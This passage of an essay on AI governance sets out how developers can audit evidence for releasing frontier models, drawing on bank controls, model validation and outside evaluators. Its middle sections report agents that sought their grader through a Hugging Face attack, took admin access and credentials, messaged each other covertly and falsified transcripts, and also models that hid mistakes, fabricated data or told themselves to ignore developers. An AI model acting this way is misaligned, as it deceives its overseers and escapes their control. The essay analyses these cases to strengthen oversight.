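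In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to do laboratory work with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on steps in making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

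With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its results were compatible with a completion rate with AI anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. People with AI tended to get further through the individual steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the data were also compatible with no benefit.

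AI made a much bigger difference when the work took place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. An approver could cite the laboratory trial for releasing a model or the computer study for holding it back. To choose between them, she needs a view on whether attackers mostly lack knowledge or practical skill.

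She also has to allow for the age of the evidence, because models have improved greatly since mid-2025 and neither study is a good guide to a release in late 2026. Repeating the trial for each new model would take at least two months and still might not settle the question. Earlier studies were smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a laboratory study by Anthropic with eight participants and another pilot with ten.

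The problem extends beyond biology. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in the benchmarks' definitions of what was being measured, choice of tasks and scoring of answers, and concluded that these weaknesses undermined the claims researchers based on the benchmarks.

### Pass marks depend on judgement

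An approver can check whether the manufacturer owes $2 million. It is harder to check whether a model has reached OpenAI's second tier of biological risk, because that tier is defined by "meaningful" help to a novice, which has no unit. The framework does set a baseline for comparison, the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's final determination takes test scores into account, but it also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

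Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument for safety. This avoids relying on a single number, but it gives an approver less to hold a developer to. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

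These thresholds also describe what a model can do, but the approver has to judge risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises developers for using capability as a proxy for risk instead of stating how likely and how severe a harm would be. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that companies often don't specify whether they assume the user is a novice or an expert, even though a model that is little use to one might be very dangerous with the other.

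Experts can also disagree about the same answers. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, three experts in chemical and biological safety scored the same 50 transcripts for how safely the models had acted. Their average scores were 62.9, 62.1 and 51.2 out of 100. An AI judge gave the transcripts an average of about 82.5, which was 23.8 points above the experts' average. If a developer had set the pass mark at 60, the AI judge and two of the experts would have passed the models, and the third expert would have failed them.

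The AI judge's safety scores were most inflated for the transcripts that the experts considered least safe. The judge ranked the transcripts in roughly the same order as the experts did, so a developer could use it to find the worst cases, or perhaps to compare two versions of a model. The developer should not use the judge's score to decide whether a model passes.

Human reviewers may not be a fully independent check on AI judges either. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which government testers from eight countries and the European Commission compared the verdicts of two AI judges with those of human annotators. The annotators could see the AI judges' verdicts while they worked. The same priming weakened double-checks in hospitals, and here it could have made the annotators agree with the AI judges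 more often than they would have if they had worked separately.

### What an approver can check like a payment

Many facts about an evaluation are as definite as the number of parts in a delivery. The approver can verify whether someone ran the test, which model version and settings they used, and whether the report includes every result.

She can even do a three-way match. Suppose the test plan calls for 12 tests with 50 attempts each:

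| Record | Who keeps it | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test plan, fixed before testing | The person who approved the tests | 600 |
| Log of computer use | The infrastructure team | 660 |
| Assessment | Its author | 600 |

The plan and the assessment agree, but the log contains 60 extra runs. A server may have crashed, or somebody may have repeated a test until the result looked better. The approver should get an explanation and the 60 results before she decides. This check works only if the evaluators cannot edit the log.

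*CT0* (2026), a report on a cybersecurity model, gives an example of a fixed plan. Before testing, its developers froze the prompts, pass marks, random seeds and hashes of the input files. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice it changes whenever the contents change. An approver can use one to check that nobody replaced difficult questions with easier ones. A hash of the model's weights can likewise identify the version the evaluators tested.

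The log should record the settings that the software applied, even if the plan lists different ones. In one batch of runs in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, the instructions still listed a limit of 115,000 tokens, but the software allowed 230,000. The agent passed all four attempts in that batch, but it had passed only one of eight at the same tasks when the software enforced the 115,000 limit.

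A benchmark's name is not enough to identify the test either. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* says that the research group uses 484 of the benchmark's 500 problems in its own runs. In February 2026 the group also made major changes to the software through which models attempt the problems, so scores from before and after that change aren't directly comparable, although both carry the same name.

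Companies may not need scarce AI specialists for much of this checking. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of a model from audits of the systems around it and of the company's decisions. Auditing a model takes rare expertise, and the results go out of date quickly. Auditors can check access controls and logs with ordinary IT and security skills, and release procedures with established methods. An internal auditor who could not judge a biology test could still discover that 60 runs were missing.

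But complete and accurate records would not have revealed most of the problems described above. A record that the agent failed 47 of 48 attempts on the smaller budget would be accurate. Developers could also report their SWE-bench Verified scores accurately, but those scores would still be based on a wrong answer key.

### How banks test their own risk models

Banks also rely on numbers that they cannot reconcile, such as their risk models' estimates of how many borrowers will default. From 2011, American supervisors' main guidance on these models was a letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

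The new guidance keeps "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They must understand the model, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank for people to act on their criticism. Three of the six tests of a good approver are nearly the same as these requirements.

Banks generally validate a model, or assess whether it performs as expected, before first using it. Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and any tests its developers ran. They also compare the model's estimates with what later happened, which is called outcomes analysis. Monitoring continues after approval because a model that worked last year may fail when customers or markets change.

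Back-testing is one form of outcomes analysis. Suppose a model estimates that a bank will lose more than $10 million on only 1% of trading days. Over 250 trading days, the bank should expect two or three such losses. If it has ten, the model is almost certainly wrong, because bad luck alone would produce that many less than once in a thousand years. Validators can find the error without knowing the true risk in advance, as long as they have a definite forecast and enough days to test it.

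### A back-test for an AI model

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have developed something similar for AI. They take real conversations with an earlier model and have the new model rewrite the last answer without seeing the original. AI graders then count how often the new model misbehaves, which gives a forecast of the rate after release. Later, the same graders measure the actual rate in real conversations.

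The team fixed its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although it had updated the method after the model's release. It also applied the method to earlier releases. When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Where the team could compare it with OpenAI's traditional tests, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the tests. The method is therefore much better than those tests at showing an approver whether a new model is worse than the old one.

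The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive, and those for GPT-5.4 were overall no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast was for how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases in every 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A bank that underestimated its days of heavy losses by the same factor would have about 52 a year instead of two or three. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real environment, which engineers may be able to fix.

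The method also reduces the problem of evaluation awareness, because the model receives real users' messages. The rate at which GPT-5.2 labelled simulated conversations as tests was much closer to its rate for real use than to its rate for traditional evaluations. Outsiders can make rougher forecasts from a public collection of conversations. These were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with about 1.8 for forecasts from OpenAI's own data. An outsider's second forecast is still not a reconciliation, but it gives the approver a figure that the developer did not produce.

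Neither forecast would help much with the rarest failures. As Williams and colleagues point out, a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. A new model may also have abilities that nobody tried to use in the old conversations.

### Is model validation the better precedent?

Model validation is a better guide than dual approval for judging the evidence behind a release. Dual approval in payments depends on the checker being able to find out whether the payment is correct. In model validation, experts assume that every estimate has limits and try to find them before anyone relies on the estimate too heavily. The approver of a frontier model likewise needs experts to find the limits of its evaluations.

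The 2026 guidance also says that if a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it should pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected and consider restricting its use. An AI developer could apply this by releasing a model to a small group while experts finish testing it. This would not work if the developer publishes the model's weights.

The guidance gives less support to strict segregation of duties. It states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk staff, but it also warns about conflicts of interest between the people who develop models and those who validate them. An AI developer could therefore let the staff who trained a model help validate it, as in the conflict matrix, but someone else would need to challenge their conclusions.

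Supervisors have not endorsed this approach for frontier AI. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models as too new and fast-changing. The OCC, which supervises national banks, announced in its notice *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it plans to ask for information about banks' use of these models. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. It is a useful description of good practice, but it offers no evidence that AI companies would adopt that practice under commercial pressure.

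Validators at banks can also fail. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's reviewers approved a new model for estimating potential losses in one of its trading portfolios. The model roughly halved the reported risk, partly because of a spreadsheet error. The portfolio lost more than $6 billion that year. The traders had wanted a lower figure, much as a product team wants a reassuring evaluation.

The biggest difference between the two kinds of model is how quickly they can be proved wrong. A bank can learn from 250 trading days a year and can survive most of its bad days. An AI developer cannot wait for several biological attacks to find out whether its estimate was too low. It can only back-test forecasts of more common events that might precede one, such as users getting past a filter or a model ignoring an instruction to stop. Before each release, the assessor could forecast how often these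 events will happen and state which results would lead the company to restrict the model. A month later, the approver could compare the forecast with the real figures and trust the assessor's next forecast more or less accordingly.

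## Keep the model from shaping its own assessment

The bank's controls exist to stop people from tampering with the invoice for the manufacturer's $2 million payment. The money itself cannot alter the invoice, but a frontier model can write code, operate a computer and send messages, and evaluators often let it do all three during a test. If they secure the test badly, the model can change the evidence that the approver will read, which puts it in a position like that of Leeson, who made trades and also kept the records of them.

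A model can affect its own assessment by writing or repairing the evaluation code, grading the results, or reaching the grading material during the test. Developers deliberately give models the coding and grading because it saves time. In July 2026, many of OpenAI's models went looking for the grader, which OpenAI had never intended.

### When a model repairs its own test

Evaluation code sets up the tasks, gives them to the model and records what happens. It often breaks, and a good coding model is an obvious tool for fixing it. Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report published with the model in February 2026, that staff had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure and analyse results under time pressure. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tools that measure it, but considered the risk low for Opus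 4.6. This reasoning is slightly circular, since the company's view of the model came partly from evaluations.

A model can distort a test of itself without any bad intent. Suppose a test of a dangerous ability keeps crashing, and the model being tested fixes this by counting every crashed run as a failure. The test now finishes, but if 30 of the 50 runs crashed, the model looks much less capable than it is. A tired engineer could make the same mistake, so a second person should read every change to the code.

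Evaluators can also run the repaired code on an older model whose score they know, and on a prepared set of right and wrong answers. If the older model's score changes, something is wrong with the repair. These checks would miss a change that affects only the new model, so having an earlier model do the repairs is safer.

Some models have hidden their mistakes on purpose. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes one from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which models tried to conceal mistakes, invent missing historical data and hide mismatches between versions of a source. In another case, a model fabricated earnings data it could not find. If a model did this while repairing an evaluation, the approver would receive a tidy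 report with a false score.

An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions to itself in summaries of its work, including instructions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. If a model works on evaluation code over several sessions, a reviewer should therefore read its notes as well as its code. OpenAI chose to publish these cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often models behave this way.

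### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

The clearest evidence of models pursuing the grader comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face attack.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

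The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret strings, so they had little need for an answer key. But they believed the scorer would also read the records of their work and reject a string obtained the wrong way. So they looked for ways to make cheating look legitimate, and hoped that other ExploitGym runs stored at Hugging Face would show them what the scorer checked.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's version of the test did not check how an agent had found the string, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores. The missing check was also a problem for the evaluators, because an agent could have passed by submitting a string it got by cheating, and its score would then have overstated its hacking ability.

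Impossible tasks seem to have made the problem much worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Evaluators usually treat broken tasks as noise in a score, but here they also gave models a reason to attack the scoring. It is better to let a model report that a task looks impossible, and give it credit when it is right, than to remove every unsolved task, because some are merely difficult and may be the first to reveal a new ability.

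OpenAI had also accidentally encouraged this behaviour. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files or evaluation code, and the training then reinforced this behaviour.

OpenAI reports that the agents later got further into its systems, gaining full administrator access between 13 and 19 July to a research cluster that supported its virtual machines. They also reached cloud secrets, which are stored credentials such as passwords and keys. METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so it neither confirms nor contradicts this account.

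An approver who learns of such a break-in should discard any test score from the affected computers unless someone can reconstruct it from records the agents could not reach.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. The agents also had reduced safeguards. We therefore can't estimate from the incident how often a typical release candidate would try to reach its grader, but it shows that a developer has to plan for the possibility.

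### Records that a model can change

An accountant can usually trust a bank statement because nobody at the company can edit it. METR's investigators had two main records, about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and a copy of the message board, and agents had tried to tamper with both.

At least 20% of the agents in the data showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The false entries METR found were small, obvious experiments. The investigators looked for subtler ones and found none, but they could not rule them out because good tampering is designed to be hard to detect.

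The investigators also did something close to a reconciliation. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is good evidence that few agents were missing, but weaker evidence that nobody had changed the messages, because the agents already had enough access to edit the board when OpenAI copied it on 20 July.

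The agents' written reasoning was more reliable. They showed little interest in altering it, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it, and some wrote openly about faking evidence. OpenAI tries to preserve this openness by not grading models' reasoning during training, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to write that way regardless of what it is doing.

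That separation has failed at least once. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, in some training runs. It found no clear loss in its ability to monitor the models but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's analysis and mostly agreed with it. An approver should know about any such accident before relying on a model's reasoning as evidence.

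### Is a second AI an independent checker?

Anthropic's policy anticipates some of these problems. It recommends, again for the whole industry, that once AI systems can do much of the research behind risk assessments, developers should consider carefully whether "much of the key evidence is suspect" because AI systems may have manipulated it. This is hard to do if the people considering the evidence need AI to read it.

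METR's investigators were in this position when they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One copy missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators didn't find some of these errors until later, and they expected that others remained.

The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI analyst review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was. METR saw no sign that either analyst was lying, but was not confident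 that it would have noticed if one had been.

Two copies of the same model are a little like two logins that a bank administrator creates for himself. Different instructions may help one copy catch the other's mistakes, but both have the same knowledge and blind spots. Two models from one developer probably share much of their training data and methods, so their errors are likely correlated too.

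Choosing a model from another company does not ensure that its errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

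AI graders may also favour their own work. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers had too little data to establish a bias. These models are now very old, and neither study tested graders on safety evaluations.

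A developer can measure this problem in its own AI graders, much as it can test human approvers by planting faults. It could have experts carefully grade 100 transcripts, then give the same transcripts to two AI graders. If each grader gets 10 wrong and six of those are the same transcripts, the second grader adds little, even if a different company made it.

### Who may touch the test material

Most of these problems call for the remedy Barings needed, which is to keep whoever is under review away from the records. The table shows how this applies to a model release.

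| Material | Who controls it | What the tested model may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test environment | An infrastructure engineer who did not train the model | Change files in a temporary workspace, which staff delete after each run |
| Evaluation code | The evaluators, with a second person reading every change | Nothing |
| Answer key and grading code | A custodian outside the training team | Nothing, since grading takes place on a separate computer after the run |
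| Transcripts and logs | The infrastructure team, on a system that accepts new entries but no edits | Generate entries by working, but never change or delete them |
| Final grades | The evaluators, who regrade a sample without AI | Nothing |

The limits have to cover every agent that the tested model can instruct or exchange messages with. Otherwise, the model could get another agent to fetch the answer key. A small developer can give custody of the key to whoever sets the pass mark. The custodian should also keep the key out of training data, where it would spoil the test for later models.

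People cannot reproduce every result, so they should start with those that would do the most damage if wrong. These are mainly scores close to a pass mark and results that would make a dangerous model look safe, such as failure at a weapons task. Someone other than the original evaluator should rerun these tests in a clean copy of the environment. She should grade the answers before she sees the AI grader's verdicts, just as the second nurse should not hear the first one's calculation.

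A random sample of the remaining runs can reveal tampering that nobody suspected. Suppose an evaluation has 600 runs, and 42 of the transcripts (7%) contain false entries. A sample of 40 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At half an hour per transcript, reading the sample takes 20 hours. If only six transcripts contain false entries, the same chance requires a sample of 235, which takes nearly 120 hours to read. Both sample sizes are enough only if the reader recognises false entries.

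### Why use AI reviewers anyway

Long transcripts take people too long to read. Many of METR's 1,300 transcripts ran to several million tokens. If each had only a million, together they would contain roughly a billion words, and one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators had six days on site and used about $400,000 worth of free API credits from OpenAI. They concluded that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI.

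AI systems are also becoming useful at this kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own agents. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. On those figures, a developer has better reason to let agents watch for problems in a test than to let them rewrite the software it runs on.

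Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development activities and have AI systems search them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. The logs would be too long for any affordable number of employees to read in full.

An approver can check an AI reviewer's warning more easily than its all-clear. If the reviewer flags a false entry in run 412, the approver can open that run and look, but if it reports that all 600 runs are clean, she has to trust it or check them all herself. A developer can therefore let an AI reviewer hold up a release until a person has investigated, but should not count its all-clear as one of the two approvals.

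## Bring in outside evaluators and auditors

Everyone who has checked the model so far either works for the developer or is an AI system the developer chose. A CEO who badly wants a launch has some power over all of them. Banks reduce this problem by showing their records to people they do not employ, and AI developers have begun to do the same. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices.

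### Testing, judging and auditing

People use "external evaluation" for three different jobs:

| Job | Question | Nearest equivalent at a bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing the model | What can it do, and what does it tend to do? | A counterparty confirms a transaction |
| Judging the safety argument | Does the evidence show that the release is safe enough? | A supervisor challenges the bank's view of its risks |
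| Auditing the procedure | Did the company follow its own rules? | An auditor checks the bank's controls |

An audit confirmation is a statement from the other party to a transaction about what its records show, and it has to come directly from that party. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. The Financial Times reported that its auditor, EY, had for years failed to ask a Singapore bank directly about money that Wirecard claimed to hold there. An outside tester makes the same mistake if she comments on scores that the developer sends her instead of running the model herself.

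OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of hacking, deception, planning laboratory work and working alone for long periods. These tests are only loosely comparable to a counterparty's confirmation of a payment, because the counterparty took part in the payment, while a tester knows only what she can discover with the time and access the developer gives her.

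A supervisor reads a bank's account of its risks, challenges it and compares it with what other banks report. METR did something similar for AI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their written reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one about all of them. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company is about to release a model.

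Auditing a procedure is narrower than evaluating a model, and auditors can often answer yes or no to questions such as whether the approver had the test reports before she signed. A company with poor rules can pass an audit and still release a dangerous model, and a company can also fail an audit when its model is safe.

### Internal audit and the three lines

Many banks divide their own staff into three lines. The first is the managers who run the business and are responsible for the risks they take. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who set limits and challenge those managers. The third is the internal auditors, who check whether everyone else's controls work and report to the board so that the CEO cannot suppress their findings.

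In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett explains how AI companies could copy this arrangement. Research and product teams would form the first line and a risk team the second. The person who approves releases also fits best in the second line. An internal auditor would then check the approver's work, for instance by looking for releases that went out without approval.

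In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argued that internal auditors could find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and hear from whistleblowers. He also warned that audits add friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors recognise bad practices. Barings' auditors recognised that Leeson should not be running the back office, but the bank left him in charge of it.

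Gomez and colleagues turned this proposal into practical choices, such as how often to audit. They cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company that audits once a year would release about three models between audits. Annual audits may be acceptable for escalation rules and decision rights, which change slowly, but not for findings about a model.

Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed audit team, in which a chief audit executive employed by the company brings in outside specialists. The executive can read the most sensitive material, while each specialist sees only what the job requires. The company can also have auditors work in a secure room and cut off their access when they finish. In December 2025, the researchers saw little evidence that anyone was checking AI developers' governance in this way.

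### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

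Anthropic compared the team to resident bank examiners, whom supervisors place inside the largest banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

METR's first large report from inside Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's policy calls for much stronger safeguards if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly caused much of the increase. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic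 supplied free tokens for the work.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling, but readers could not tell how close to a doubling it was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 for one leading indicator.

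In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR accepted the conclusion about risk while disputing a step in the reasoning behind it, as a good supervisor would.

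Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic had the right here to redact any non-public information, which covers much more than the categories it announced in October. METR began the work two months before that announcement, so older terms may have applied.

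### Who chooses Anthropic's reviewers

At companies listed in the United States, the board's audit committee, rather than managers, must appoint the outside auditor. Anthropic has had a similar rule for its Risk Reports since April 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the company's choice of reviewers and can request a review itself.

The timing of the outside review is less good. Under its policy, Anthropic sends a report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks them for public comments within 30 days. By then the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report, so the reviewers can improve the next decision more easily than the current one. Anthropic wants to work towards having reviewers finish before the board and the Trust review the report, and may later require this.

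An outside review is compulsory only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, or if the Trust asks for one. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. A company that estimated its acceleration at 1.9 could avoid a compulsory review that it would face at 2.0, and this is the kind of estimate an outsider should check. The Trust can still request a review in such a case, which is a useful safeguard.

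Anthropic also commissions an outside review of procedure about once a year. The reviewer, who is the auditor in the table above, can determine whether the two executives approved a report and passed it to the board with the internal criticism attached, but the policy does not ask the reviewer to judge whether they were right to approve it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Sam Altman also promised outside evaluators employee-like access. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November was narrower. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that their access does not meet Altman's commitment.

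Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, has the longest announced stay. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own controls, and whether anyone could detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

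Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations during a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the terms. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will work with at least one.

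| Outsider | Who pays | Access | What the company can hold back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | METR took no fee for its acceleration study; Anthropic supplied tokens | Laptops, offices and internal tools | Material in set categories, more in the acceleration study |
| Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Reviewers may not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies | The report, nearly always without redactions | Confidential information, but not criticism |
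| Anthropic's reviewer of procedure | Presumably Anthropic, which commissions the review | Not specified in the policy | Not specified in the policy |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | A handful of models and selected evaluations | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

OpenAI may also ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

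Companies can also seek to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI wanted time to fix any problems assessors found before they published their findings. Such delays are normal for security flaws, because early publication helps attackers. A delay makes less sense when assessors find that the company's safety argument is weak, because attackers can't use that finding.

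Critics have focused on assessors' access to people. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

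Von Arx's point about blind spots seems right. An engineer's casual remark may be the only way for an outsider to learn that staff abandoned a test or stopped trusting a monitor. The restriction on publishing such remarks does less harm than the approved list, because Apollo can search for other evidence once it knows where to look. An employee with a serious worry is also unlikely to raise it if her employer has to be told first.

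None of these outsiders can stop a release. Transluce comes closest because it can take disputes over access or redactions to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which has the authority to delay a launch. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, but the six-week pilot is not tied to any particular launch.

The comparison with bank examiners is weakest on this point, because Anthropic and OpenAI can let an agreement with an outside evaluator lapse. A bank cannot dismiss its examiner, who works for an agency that can order the bank to stop an activity. Banks do help pay for their examiners, since the OCC gets most of its money from fees on the banks it supervises, but this works tolerably well because the banks cannot refuse to pay.

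### What the law requires

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but such a pledge leaves the details to them. Legislators have so far asked for less, although some bills before Congress would go much further.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires | Does a release wait for an outsider? |
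| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 8 | Covers companies that signed the code | Make somebody responsible for assessing risk management, and report the results to the board | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
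| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Independent audits every year from 2028 | No, since the audits are annual |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release | Formally, no |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Accept government evaluators inside the company | It could, since the government could block a dangerous model |

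Commitment 8 is mainly about internal assurance. Gomez and colleagues explain that a company that signs must document who assesses its handling of severe risks but can give the job to its own staff. Other parts of the code cover testing by outsiders.

The California and New York laws rely on publicity and fines. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, or about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

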